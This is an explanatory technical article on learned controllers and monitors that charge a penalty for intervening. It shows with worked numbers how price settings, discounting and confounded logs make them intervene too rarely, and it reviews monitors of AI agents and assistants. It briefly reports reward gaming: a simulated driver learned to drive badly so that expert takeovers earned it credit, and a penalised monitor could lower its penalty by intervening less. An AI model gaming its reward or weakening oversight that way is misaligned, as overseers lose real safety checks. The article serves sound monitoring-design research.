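# Learned controllers that pay a price for intervening: how they come to intervene too rarely, and when they should call a human

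## What the controller decides, what it learns from, and what intervening too rarely means

A learned controller is software that watches a process and repeatedly decides whether to let it continue, intervene by changing or stopping what would otherwise happen, or ask a human. The process might be an AI agent working on a task, a conversation, or a patient in intensive care. Engineers usually train the controller on records of past cases rather than writing its rules by hand. The training objective adds the harm that follows when things go wrong to a penalty for each intervention. The penalty is there for a good reason, because intervening takes time and attention and sometimes does damage. But it is also one of several ways a controller can learn not to intervene when it should.

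### Two controllers

One kind of controller watches an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, built one for agents that do chores in ALFWorld, a simulated household. After every step, the controller reads features of the run so far and chooses whether to let the agent continue, hand the task to a stronger model, or quit. A finished task scores 1, a failed one −1 and an abandoned one 0. Each handoff subtracts 0.05 from the score and each step subtracts 0.01. Ignoring the step penalty, handoffs raise the average score if they turn more than one failure in forty into a success.

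Monitors of roughly this kind are already in commercial use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each of a coding agent's tool calls and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The software goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic says the design balances preventing harm against not interrupting people, but does not claim to have trained the classifier on an explicit sum of the two.

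The other kind recommends treatment. In septic shock, an infection drives blood pressure dangerously low. Doctors start with the drug norepinephrine and may add a second, vasopressin, but they disagree about when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the hospital records of 3,608 patients in California, divided into one-hour blocks. The model recommends whether to start vasopressin in each hour, for up to 120 hours. On records from 227 other American hospitals, the learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while clinicians had started it in 31%. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an earlier system, the "AI Clinician", which learned from data on 17,083 intensive-care patients in four-hour blocks and suggested doses of fluid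 and norepinephrine.

### The objective

Control theorists have a name for problems in which every action costs something and doing nothing is free: impulse control. Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Timing is Everything*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions lead to good results over time. Their motivating cases are transaction fees, fuel, and the wear that repeated action causes in machinery. Their learner maximises reward minus a strictly positive cost for each action, and it splits the choice in two: whether to act at all, and if so, how. Put harm in place of reward, make the charge the same for every intervention, and the task becomes to minimise

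$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \left(h_t + \lambda a_t\right)\right]$$

The symbols are as follows.

- π is the policy: the rule that takes what the controller can observe and returns an action.
- $t$ numbers the decision points, and $T$ is the last of them.
- $h_t$ is the harm that occurs at point $t$.
- $a_t$ is 1 if the controller intervenes at that point and 0 if it lets the process continue, so that the sum of the $a_t$ is the number of interventions.
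- λ, the penalty weight, is the charge for one intervention, in the same units as harm.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks whatever comes later.
- $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the ways events may unfold when the controller follows π.

With γ at 1, the formula is expected harm plus λ times the expected number of interventions. Kalimouttou and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and repeated the analysis at 0.95 and 0.90. A death 24 hours away keeps 79% of its weight at 0.99, but only 8% at 0.90. The penalty for an intervention applies immediately, while the harm it prevents would often come later, so a low γ biases the controller against intervening even when λ is right.

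Harm and λ have to be in the same unit, so someone has to choose how to convert between them. In the vasopressin study, the reward combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, a score of organ failure, and norepinephrine dose. In *ABC'S of AI*, an appraisal of that study for clinicians, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) report a penalty of 20 for a death and a reward of 1 for a fall in norepinephrine dose. They object that these weights were not calibrated empirically, and that the small rewards can add up over many hours to outweigh the penalty for death. Kalimouttou and colleagues also list no penalty for starting vasopressin among the reward's components, which amounts to λ = 0 in the formula above. That may be part of why the learned rule starts the drug so often, although the published comparison cannot separate this cause from others.

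### What the controller learns from

Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error. The learner in Mguni and colleagues' work, for example, acts in a simulated environment and adjusts according to the results. No hospital would let an untrained controller experiment with withholding drugs from patients, and few companies would run one on a live system. Developers therefore use logged data (the log), which is a fixed record of past situations, the action taken in each, and what followed. The logging policy is whoever or whatever chose those actions, whether staff, a written rule or an earlier controller. The technical literature mostly calls it the "behaviour policy".

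Offline reinforcement learning tries to find the best policy from such a log without trying anything new. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives healthcare and autonomous driving as typical uses, because running an unqualified policy there is risky or expensive. *HarnessMDP* (2026) applies the method to AI agents. Its controller surrounds a fixed language model and learns from earlier runs when to retrieve evidence, call a tool, check a draft, revise it or submit it. The controller receives tool outputs, failures and the remaining budget, but not the model's internal activations.

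The controller learns from outcomes as well as from what the staff did, because a controller that only copied the staff could not reliably do better than they do. Liu explains in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* how using outcomes makes improvement possible. If one past case shows a good way to reach some intermediate state, and another shows a good way onward from it, the learner can join the two, even if no one ever did both in a single case.

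The gain depends on coverage, which is how often the log contains each action in each kind of situation. Che gives the standard measure, which is the largest ratio, over all pairs of situation and action, of how often the policy one would like to learn would produce the pair to how often the pair occurs in the log. If staff intervened in one of every fifty cases of some kind, and the better policy would intervene in all of them, the ratio for that pair is 50, provided such cases arise equally often under both. If staff never intervened, the ratio is infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general result that improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

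A learner that can still experiment corrects a wrong guess about a rare action when it eventually tries the action and sees the result. Liu points out that an offline learner cannot do this, so anything it wrongly infers about an untried action stays in the policy. For a controller, the rarely tried action is often the intervention.

The controller's decision depends on comparing what would happen with and without the intervention. More ordinary logging can't supply that comparison either, because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a log records only the outcome of the action taken. If a patient received vasopressin in the fifth hour, the record doesn't show how that patient would have fared without it. Developers have to estimate that from other patients, and the estimate goes wrong if something unrecorded influenced both the doctor's decision and the outcome (confounding).

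### When holding back is an error

The intervention benefit is the fall in expected harm from intervening instead of continuing, before any charge for the intervention. For a situation $s$,

$$b(s) = \mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid s, \text{continue}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid s, \text{intervene}]$$

Let $c$ be the true cost of an intervention, meaning the staff time, delay and side effects it causes, measured in units of harm. Under-intervention means letting the process continue when $b(s)$ is greater than $c$, and over-intervention means intervening when $b(s)$ is smaller than $c$. (Zhang and colleagues use a quantity that already includes the cost, which in this notation is $b(s) - c$.) In a process with many steps, "continue" means leaving things alone until the next decision point, so the harm from continuing that is used to calculate $b(s)$ already reflects any later chance to intervene.

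Both definitions use $c$ as the standard, not λ, which is a number the developer chose for the training objective. The value of $c$ is a fact about the world, though it is hard to measure. A controller can therefore minimise its objective perfectly and still under-intervene.

A low intervention rate is not in itself a fault, because some interventions do nothing and some do harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on the same tasks with and without a critic, a small model that predicts partway through a run that the agent will fail. When the critic raised an alarm, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's instructions. The critic predicted failure very well, with an AUROC of 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Even so, one agent's success rate on the question-answering benchmark HotPotQA fell from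 64% to 38% when the software responded to alarms by undoing its last action.

The arithmetic behind this result is short. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails when left alone, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of would-be successes that it ruins. Then

$$\text{change in success rate} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

and intervention helps only if $p$ exceeds $d/(r+d)$. In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated $r$ at about 12% and $d$ at about 56%, which puts the threshold at 82%. The agent was failing 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a gain, and the best statistically significant gain in the full run was 2.8 percentage points. Where agents mostly succeed, a critic of this kind ought to stay quiet nearly always. The two interventions were crude, though, and HotPotQA contributed only 100 tasks, so the figures for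 $d$ belong to undoing and warning and may not carry over to gentler or more capable help.

The intervention rate is also a poor guide to success when the help is more capable, as when a controller hands over to a stronger model. On 300 new ALFWorld tasks, a controller that Zhang and colleagues had trained on the outcomes of interventions handed off in 35% of runs, and 45% of runs succeeded. A controller triggered by predicted failure handed off in 48% of runs, and 37% succeeded. When every run was handed off, 40% succeeded. One reason is that many runs that are likely to fail cannot be saved. In a separate test with a near-ideal expert available, intervening was the best choice in 46% of the situations with a high failure score, and quitting was best in 48%. The online comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from better handoffs and how much from better decisions about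 when to quit.

The same caution applies to the gap between 87% and 31% in the vasopressin study. Clinicians may start the drug too rarely, the learned rule may start it too often, or both. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a randomised trial of when to start vasopressin. One strategy adds it when the dose of other blood-pressure drugs is low, and the other waits until that dose is four times as high.

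### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the definitions. A log contains 100,000 decision points of three kinds. An adverse outcome costs 100 units, and the true cost of an intervention is 2 units. Each decision point is independent of the others, so discounting doesn't apply.

| Kind of point | Number | Harm probability if left alone | Harm probability with intervention | Intervention benefit | Correct action |
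|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 98,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05 units | Continue |
| Suspicious | 1,900 | 10% | 4% | 6 units | Intervene |
| Severe | 100 | 40% | 10% | 30 units | Intervene |

The benefit column is the drop in probability times 100 units. For a suspicious point, intervening lowers the probability from 10% to 4%, a benefit of 6 units. The benefit exceeds the true cost of 2 units only on suspicious and severe points, so only those justify intervening. On routine points intervention halves the risk, but the risk is already so small that each intervention loses 1.95 units overall.

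What different policies would cost over the whole log follows directly:

| Policy: intervene on | Interventions | Expected adverse outcomes | Total cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 328 | 32,800 |
| Severe points only | 100 | 298 | 30,000 |
| Suspicious and severe points (correct) | 2,000 | 184 | 22,400 |
| 2,000 routine points | 2,000 | 327 | 36,700 |
| Every point | 100,000 | 135 | 213,500 |

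The correct policy leaves 98% of points alone, but another policy in the table with the same intervention rate does worse than never intervening. Most of the loss from not intervening comes from suspicious points rather than severe ones. Ignoring the suspicious points loses 7,600 units net, compared with 2,800 for the severe points, because suspicious points are nineteen times as common. A controller that intervenes only on severe points might look prudent to someone reading its decisions one by one, but it would forgo nearly three quarters of the available gain.

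All of this is easy because the table supplies both harm probabilities for every kind of point. A developer with a real log has neither column for certain, and the error can enter at five places:

- Price: λ is higher than the true cost of 2 units, and the controller learns to leave suspicious points alone.
- Records: staff seldom intervened in the cases that matter, or did so for reasons that nobody wrote down.
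- Training: the algorithm marks down actions with little data behind them, and intervention is such an action.
- Testing: 98,000 routine points swamp the average, and the misses among the other 2,000 hardly move it.
- Escalation: the controller passes too few cases to a human reviewer, or passes the wrong ones.

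## Setting the price of an intervention

The penalty weight λ determines how much expected harm a controller will let pass before it acts. Take a single decision with no effect on later ones. In the training objective, continuing costs the expected harm of continuing, and intervening costs the expected harm of intervening plus λ. The difference between the two harms is the intervention benefit $b(s)$, so the objective favours intervening whenever

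$$b(s) > \lambda$$

An intervention is correct when its benefit exceeds its true cost $c$. A controller that intervenes exactly when the benefit exceeds the price λ is therefore always correct if λ equals $c$. If λ is too high, the controller fails to intervene when the benefit lies between $c$ and λ.

### From a price to a probability

Most monitors produce a risk score, so the rule is easier to apply as a probability. Suppose harm follows with probability $p$ if nobody intervenes, each harm costs $L$ units, and intervention prevents a fraction $e$ of the harms. The benefit is then $peL$, and the controller intervenes when

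$$p > \frac{\lambda}{eL}$$

In the running example, $L$ is 100, and intervention cuts the risk at suspicious points from 10% to 4%, so $e$ is 0.6. At λ = 2, the risk threshold for these points is 3.3%, so the controller intervenes. At λ = 8, the threshold rises to 13.3%, and the controller does not intervene at any of the 1,900 suspicious points. It still intervenes at the severe points, where the benefit is 30 units, but the log contains 298 expected adverse outcomes, 114 more than the 184 under the correct policy. Above λ = 30, the controller never intervenes.

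The mistake would not show up in the training results. At λ = 8, the severe-only policy costs 30,600 units and the correct policy costs 34,400, so the optimiser has correctly minimised the objective it was given by choosing the severe-only policy. At the true cost of 2 units per intervention, however, the severe-only policy is 7,600 units worse than the correct one.

The rule comes from cost-sensitive learning, the part of machine learning that deals with mistakes of unequal cost. Charles Elkan's 2001 paper *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* derives the threshold from a table with one cost for each pairing of decision and truth. For a controller, continuing costs 0 if no harm was coming and $L$ if it was. Intervening costs λ if no harm was coming and λ + (1 − $e$)$L$ if it was. A needless intervention therefore costs λ more than continuing, and a missed one costs $eL$ − λ more than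 intervening. Elkan's threshold is the first difference divided by the sum of the two, which is λ/($eL$), the formula above.

A developer who leaves a risk classifier at the usual cut-off of 50% unintentionally sets a price. For suspicious points in the example, that cut-off corresponds to λ = 30, fifteen times the true cost. The formula also shows that a risk score is enough to decide whether to intervene only if $e$ is the same everywhere, which is one reason some developers train controllers on the value of intervening instead.

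When decisions affect one another, the price changes too. Let $H_0$ and $H_1$ be the expected future harm after continuing and after intervening, and $N_0$ and $N_1$ the expected number of further interventions in each case. Leaving discounting aside, the controller should intervene when

$$H_0 - H_1 > \lambda\,(1 + N_1 - N_0)$$

If intervening now makes a later intervention unnecessary half the time, the effective price is half of λ. If it tends to provoke further interventions, the effective price is a multiple of λ. This happened in one run of 100 HotPotQA questions by Vasudev and colleagues, whose critic triggered at least three interventions on 78 of them.

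### How the price rises without anyone raising it

Discounting is one cause, because it shrinks delayed harm but leaves the charge for intervening whole. A benefit of 6 units that arrives 50 steps later counts as 3.6 units at γ = 0.99 and as 0.46 at γ = 0.95. With λ at its correct value of 2, a controller trained at 0.99 would still intervene for that benefit, and one trained at 0.95 would not. Dividing λ by the discount gives the price that the controller in effect pays:

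| Steps until the harm | Effective price at γ = 0.99 | Effective price at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 3.3 | 26 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 338 |

The length of a step matters as much as γ. If the vasopressin researchers had divided their hourly records into five-minute steps and left γ at 0.99, a death 24 hours away would have kept about 5.5% of its weight instead of 79%. A developer can set γ to 1 when the process has a definite end. Otherwise, it makes sense to choose the discount per hour or per day and then calculate the effective price at the usual delay before harm occurs.

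Capping the measured harm has a similar effect. Developers often clip large penalties to keep training stable, or score harm on a scale with a fixed top. Suppose an action has a 0.1% risk of losing 10,000 units, and intervening would halve that risk. The benefit of intervening is 5 units, well above the true cost. If the training code caps every loss at 100 units, the benefit shrinks to 0.05 units, and the case looks like a routine one.

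The same cost can also be counted twice. If an intervention delays a task and the harm measure already penalises late tasks, a λ that includes the delay counts it again. Suppose this doubles the price from 2 units to 4. The controller still intervenes on a suspicious point with a benefit of 6. It also still intervenes if the price is correctly set at 2 but the benefit is discounted at 0.99 over 50 steps, which reduces it to 3.6. With both errors, the benefit of 3.6 is below the price of 4, so the controller does not intervene, and testing each error separately would not reveal this failure.

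A controller trained to look only one step ahead is the limiting case, because it gives later harm no weight. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, studied this with a simulated car that a language model steers from a written description of the road. The car moves at constant speed, and every half second the model chooses left, right or straight on. Their guardrail, ReGuard, learns from the simulator how close the car will come to a collision if it steers as well as possible from then on. It takes over when the proposed action would make a crash unavoidable. Driving on its own, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 44.4% for a "myopic" alternative rewarded for each answer separately.

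The 33-point gap should not be attributed to foresight, because the two policies also differed in algorithm, source of reward and training time. ReGuard was trained with double deep Q-learning on true outcomes in the simulator, over 66 hours. The myopic policy was trained with proximal policy optimisation on the verdicts of a language-model judge, over 16 hours on the same type of graphics card. The judge was also asked whether each action would keep the car safe in the future, but the language models tested were bad at such questions. A third policy used the myopic method with rewards taken from a driver that knew the true state of the road. It succeeded in 81.9% of runs, slightly more than ReGuard. Rewarding one answer at a time therefore did little harm as long as the reward already reflected the distant consequences.

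A second experiment gives better evidence about the horizon. Pandya and colleagues trained a monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause an immediate crash. When it raised an alarm, it handed control to the 81.9% policy. Success rates barely improved, because by then often no manoeuvre could save the car. The monitor's training method again differed from ReGuard's, but a label that covers only one step cannot mark a car that is two steps from an unavoidable crash.

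ReGuard also intervened too rarely. It flagged only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery failed. ReGuard had no penalty for intervening, so λ cannot be the cause. Pandya and colleagues found that it overestimated its ability to recover later, which makes intervening now seem less useful.

### The case for a high price

All of this might suggest setting λ low to be safe. The experiments by Vasudev and colleagues are the best argument against that. Their condition $p > d/(r+d)$, in which $r$ is the share of failures rescued and $d$ the share of successes ruined, fits into the threshold rule directly. If a ruined success costs as much as any other failure, the controller should intervene when

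$$p > \frac{d + \lambda/L}{r + d}$$

When $d$ is zero, this is the earlier formula with $r$ in place of $e$. Even a small $d$ raises the threshold a lot, because most cases would turn out well without an intervention. If interventions in the running example turned 5% of harmless suspicious points into harmful ones, the threshold at λ = 2 would rise from 3.3% to 10.8%, and it would be correct to leave suspicious points alone.

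Vasudev and colleagues measured both rates for three agents, pooling HotPotQA with GAIA, a set of harder tasks for AI assistants. The break-even column is calculated from their counts.

| Agent | Rescued ($r$) | Ruined ($d$) | Break-even failure rate | HotPotQA success: alone, best with critic | GAIA success: alone, best with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 25% | 15% | 37% | 70%, 70% | 34%, 31% |
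| Qwen-3-8B | 17% | 22% | 56% | 57%, 55% | 19%, 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 12% | 35% | 75% | 64%, 38% | 47%, 17% |

On HotPotQA every agent failed less often than its break-even rate, and no form of intervention helped any of them. All the losses there came from interventions in the first step or two, when the agent already had the right answer. For example, when asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen immediately gave the correct answer, "Gweilo". After three alarms it gave the term in Chinese characters, which the benchmark counted as wrong. MiniMax lost about 26 points, and the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

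The condition is less reliable as a forecast than Vasudev and colleagues suggest. It holds by arithmetic on the tasks where $r$ and $d$ were measured, but it predicts results on new tasks only if those rates carry over. GLM fails 66% of GAIA tasks and Qwen 81%, both well above the break-even rates in the table, so the pooled figures imply gains of about ten points for each. Both agents' scores fell instead, although GAIA contributed only 30 tasks, too few to detect changes smaller than about 12 points.

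The only success was a gain of 2.8 points on ALFWorld, where Qwen succeeds so rarely that interventions have few successes to ruin. The pilot had implied a gain of 4.7 points. The full run of 202 tasks could reliably detect only changes of about 4 points, and Vasudev and colleagues treat its result as evidence of the effect's direction rather than its size. The pilot's estimate of $d$ is also weak because it depends entirely on about five successes, from 50 tasks at a success rate of 11%.

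A high price λ is justified where interventions are disruptive and the watched process mostly succeeds, but λ need not be high at every step. The damage on HotPotQA came from the first two steps, so forbidding interventions there recovers two to three points without raising the price of later ones. Making interventions less disruptive would lower their true cost. If the harm measure already counts successes ruined by intervening, the benefit $b(s)$ includes them, and raising λ to account for them would count them twice.

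### Four ways to choose λ

The most direct way to set the price is to add up the staff time, delay and damage that an intervention causes, and convert the total into units of harm. Developers can measure the damage in a pilot. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention. A human reviewer's time is harder to value, because its value depends on what else is waiting for that person. But the conversion needn't always be precise. In the running example, any λ between 0.05 and 6 gives the correct policy, since no kind of point has a benefit in that range. Real cases are less neatly grouped, so each increase in λ usually stops the controller from intervening in a few more of them.

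Where nobody will commit to a number, the developer can train controllers at many values of λ and plot harm against intervention rate. For the running example such a sweep gives four policies:

| λ | Intervention rate | Expected adverse outcomes | Interventions per additional outcome prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | 0% | 328 | – |
| 6 to 30 | 0.1% | 298 | 3 |
| 0.05 to 6 | 2% | 184 | 17 |
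| Below 0.05 | 100% | 135 | 2,000 |

The last column lets a hospital manager or product owner make the choice by deciding how many interruptions are worth making to prevent one adverse outcome. If an interruption has a true cost of 2 units and an adverse outcome does 100 units of harm, the limit is 50, so 17 interruptions are well worth making and 2,000 are far too many.

A sweep of intervention thresholds has to include never intervening. Vasudev and colleagues varied the risk score at which their critic intervened for Qwen on HotPotQA from 0.4 to 0.9. Success ranged from 43% to 54%, peaking at 0.7, while the agent reached 57% without intervention. A developer who compared only the six thresholds would have chosen 0.7 and lowered success by three percentage points. The results are also noisy, as expected with 100 questions, so small differences between neighbouring thresholds mean little.

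The third way is to cap the number of interventions and let the training algorithm find the price. Suppose the controller may intervene $C$ times on average. The problem is then to minimise harm subject to that limit, and the standard method introduces a Lagrange multiplier, a price that adjusts itself until the limit holds:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t h_t\right] + \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t a_t\right] - C\right)$$

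Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ, which rises if the policy intervenes more often than $C$ and falls if it intervenes less often. At the solution, λ equals the harm that one more permitted intervention would prevent. If the policy would stay below $C$ even with λ at zero, λ falls to zero.

A final λ well above the true cost $c$ means that the cap is making the controller intervene too rarely. With a cap of 1,000 interventions in the running example, the controller intervenes on the 100 severe points and 900 of the suspicious ones, and λ settles at 6. Since the true cost is 2, the cap loses 4 units on each of the 1,000 suspicious points it excludes. If the cap is instead 10,000, the controller uses the surplus 8,000 interventions on routine points, losing 1.95 units on each, because the objective includes no cost for interventions below the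 cap. Keeping the measured cost in the objective alongside the cap prevents this. A fixed cap also doesn't adjust if the number of dangerous cases doubles next month.

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a multiplier of this kind to train a simulated driver. An expert policy took over whenever the learner picked an action the expert would be very unlikely to choose. With no limit on takeovers, the learner came to drive badly, because the expert would then take over and earn rewards that were credited to the learner. Tested without the expert, it drove straight off the road, and its success rate was 0%. With a limit of 20 takeovers per episode, it reached 85%, close to the expert's 86%.

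Peng and colleagues' method, EGPO, shows that λ can be hard to adjust. If λ moves only in proportion to the current excess, it overshoots and swings back. They therefore used a PID controller, a standard tool in industrial control, which also responds to the accumulated excess and to how fast the excess is changing. Without the PID controller, success fell to 67%. When they made the expert so strict that it took over all the time, the limit became impossible to meet, λ grew very large, and training suffered.

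In EGPO, the penalty falls on the learner, whose bad driving causes the takeovers, and a fixed rule decides when the expert steps in. The learner can therefore reduce its penalty only by driving more like the expert. This matters to anyone copying the design, because a controller penalized for its own interventions can reduce the penalty by intervening less, whether or not the process it watches has become safer.

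The fourth way is a fixed budget. Unlike a limit on the average, which can tolerate a bad week, a budget can run out, and then no more interventions are possible. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025), following earlier work by Considine and colleagues, applies this to heat alerts. Each day, the controller decides whether to issue an alert, given the weather, the alerts already issued and the number left for the season. The reward reflects the hospital admissions that alerts prevent.

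Nobody sets λ here, but each alert still has a price, which is the value of the best later use of it. If $V(B)$ is the harm that $B$ remaining alerts could still prevent from tomorrow on, the controller should issue one today when

$$b(s) > V(B) - V(B-1)$$

Suppose one alert remains and the season has two days left. Tomorrow an alert will prevent 30 units of harm with probability 0.2, and 6 units otherwise, so the price of using it today is the 10.8 units it would prevent tomorrow on average. An alert that would prevent only 6 units today should wait. On the last day the price is zero, so the same alert should be issued. The price therefore depends on how many days and alerts are left, and a low alert rate early in the season may be sensible. The public may also respond less after frequent alerts, which adds to the price of each one.

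A budget can also refill over time. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) models the attention of electricity grid operators as a budget of at most 3 units. Each alarm from the software uses 1 unit, and the budget regains 1.5 units over a day without alarms. This protects operators from a stream of alerts, but even after a quiet month, the software has at most three alarms available when a crisis begins. Such a budget suits short, infrequent emergencies, but designers would need a way to override it during a long one.

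### Charging for silence

Each of these methods puts a price on intervening and none on staying silent, except through the harm that follows. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, charge for both. Their monitor, TrajSafe, follows a conversation between a user and an AI assistant. At each turn it either passes or gives the assistant an instruction, such as to ask what the user intends, to leave out detail, to steer towards a safer goal or to refuse. The reward for a whole conversation is

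$$R = (1-\lambda)(1-h) + \lambda\, s$$

where $h$ is a classifier's rating of the harm from 0 to 1, and $s$ is a score for how well the monitor judged the amount of intervention. Here λ is the weight between the two terms, set at 0.5, and not a charge per intervention.

The calibration score $s$ depends on whether the user's goal was malicious, which the training program has access to but the monitor doesn't. If the goal is harmless, the score is 1 when the monitor never intervenes. Any intervention drops it to 0.3 or less, in proportion to the share of turns left alone. If the goal is malicious, the score is 0 for no interventions and 1 for one or two, and each further intervention lowers it by 0.3.

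Under these scores, the first intervention in a five-turn conversation with a harmless user lowers the reward by 0.38, and each later one lowers it by only 0.03. With a malicious user, the first intervention raises the reward by 0.5 before any effect on harm, the second leaves it unchanged, and each further one lowers it by 0.15. Suppose a single intervention would turn a fully harmful conversation into a harmless one. Intervening once then raises the expected reward if the chance that the user is malicious exceeds about 28%. With a flat deduction of 0.38 and no penalty for silence, the threshold would be 76%.

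Guo and colleagues tested the monitor on 132 malicious and 146 harmless scenarios, with a language model playing the user:

| Assistant | Harmful outcome, malicious scenarios: alone, with TrajSafe | Needless refusal, harmless scenarios: alone, with TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4%, 9.9% | 8.9%, 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4%, 0.8% | 21.2%, 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.4%, 0.8% | 12.3%, 15.1% |

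With Llama, TrajSafe intervened on 40% of turns in malicious conversations and 5% in harmless ones, less often than any alternative tested. Before reinforcement learning, it intervened on 70% of turns in malicious conversations and 23% in harmless ones, and 41% of malicious conversations still ended in harm. With the best off-the-shelf safety classifier, 30% of malicious conversations ended in harm and needless refusals rose to 55%. With the other two assistants, some of these classifiers intervened in malicious conversations less often than TrajSafe, but at least 11% of those conversations still ended in harm.

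How much of this comes from the reward is unclear. When Guo and colleagues trained without trying several monitor responses from the same point in a conversation, harm with Llama doubled from about 10% to 20%. They did not train a version with an ordinary penalty per intervention, so how that would have compared is unknown. The allowance of two interventions suits conversations of at most five turns, and an agent that works through hundreds of steps may need far more. The harm rating stops at 1, so the worst conversation can't count for more than a moderately bad one that the classifier labels harmful with high confidence.

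The design also depends on knowing which users were malicious. Guo and colleagues built their scenarios from published benchmarks that separate malicious requests from harmless ones, so every training conversation came with a label. Logs from a live system usually have no such labels. Staff who add them afterwards may well judge a conversation by how it ended, which depends partly on whether anyone intervened.

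## Checking what the records can and cannot show

Even with the right λ, a controller still has to learn the intervention benefit $b(s)$ from the log, and estimates from the log can be wrong for several reasons. Staff may have acted on information that nobody recorded, or intervened so reliably that the data no longer show the danger. Some outcomes may be missing, and staff may never have taken some actions. Collecting more records of the same kind fixes only some of these problems, so a developer should look for them before training.

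### When staff act on something the log leaves out

In the running example, harm at the 1,900 suspicious points averages 10% without intervention and 4% with it. Suppose half of these points are mild and half are serious. Staff can see the difference, and they intervene on 10% of the mild cases and 90% of the serious ones, but the log has no field for severity.

| Kind of case | Left alone | Harms | Harm rate | Intervened on | Harms | Harm rate |
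|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 855 | 34.2 | 4% | 95 | 0.95 | 1% |
| Serious | 95 | 15.2 | 16% | 855 | 59.85 | 7% |
| Both together, as logged | 950 | 49.4 | 5.2% | 950 | 60.8 | 6.4% |

Intervention prevents three harms per hundred mild cases and nine per hundred serious ones. But 90% of the logged cases with an intervention were serious to begin with, so they end badly more often than the cases without one. As a result, the estimated benefit is −1.2 units, when the true average is +6. Ten times as many records would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. A controller trained on this log would leave every suspicious point alone, even at λ = 0, and miss the 7,600 units that correct decisions on those points would save.

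Confounding of this kind is common in medicine, where doctors give the strongest treatment to the sickest patients. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, reports a likely case from a Korean stroke registry. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder that causes strokes, the rate of recurrent stroke was one percentage point higher in those who received anticoagulants, which doctors prescribe to prevent strokes. The treated patients had suffered more severe strokes, and the comparison group contained only 527 people. Rhee attributes the result to confounding and warns against reading it as harm from the drugs.

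The log can also overstate the benefit of intervening. If staff intervened on 90% of the mild cases and 10% of the serious ones, it would show 1.6% harm with intervention and 14.8% without, a difference more than twice the true benefit. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes a well-known example. An observational study of hormone replacement therapy found 40–50% less coronary heart disease among women who took it. In the parallel randomised trial, researchers stopped the treatment early because heart disease had risen. One explanation is that women who chose the therapy also exercised more and ate better, which the data did not capture.

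If patients did better when the doctor happened to do what the learned policy recommends, that is only weak evidence that the policy is good. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* (Li, Liu and Kang, 2026) reports such a comparison for a policy that adjusts the strength of herbal treatment and carries a penalty for unnecessary increases. Patients were in remission at the next visit 70.0% of the time when the doctor's choice matched the policy, and 59.6% when it didn't. But the same comparison gives the wrong answer in the table above. A policy of never intervening on suspicious points matches what staff did in the 950 cases they left alone, where the harm rate was 5.2%, and differs from what they did in the other 950, where it was 6.4%. The comparison therefore favors this wrong policy over the correct one. Li and colleagues call for a prospective evaluation before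 anyone uses their policy routinely.

No test on the log alone can prove that confounding is absent, because the log never contains the outcome of the action not taken. The easiest check is to ask the staff what they looked at before they acted, and then see whether the log records it. If it does, the developer can compare the two actions among cases where those records match. In the example, this gives benefits of 3 and 9 units, which average to the correct 6.

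When the records lack this field, differences between members of staff can sometimes replace it. Suppose two shifts receive the same mix of suspicious cases. Both intervene on 10% of the mild ones, but the cautious shift intervenes on 90% of the serious ones and the relaxed shift on 50%. The cautious shift intervenes on 50% of all its cases and has a harm rate of 5.8%, while the relaxed shift intervenes on 30% and has a harm rate of 7.6%. We can then estimate the benefit of intervening without using severity, by dividing the 1.8-point difference in harm by the 20-point difference in intervention. The result is 9 units, which is exactly the benefit for the serious cases on which the shifts differ.

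Comparing shifts that intervene at different rates requires that cases reach the shifts by chance and that the shifts differ in nothing else that affects harm. Rhee tried the same approach with hospitals, some of which prescribe anticoagulants much more often than others. Ten of 28 patient characteristics differed significantly with the hospital's prescribing rate, so Rhee dismissed the resulting estimate. A developer can run the same balance check across shifts in an afternoon.

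### When good care hides the danger

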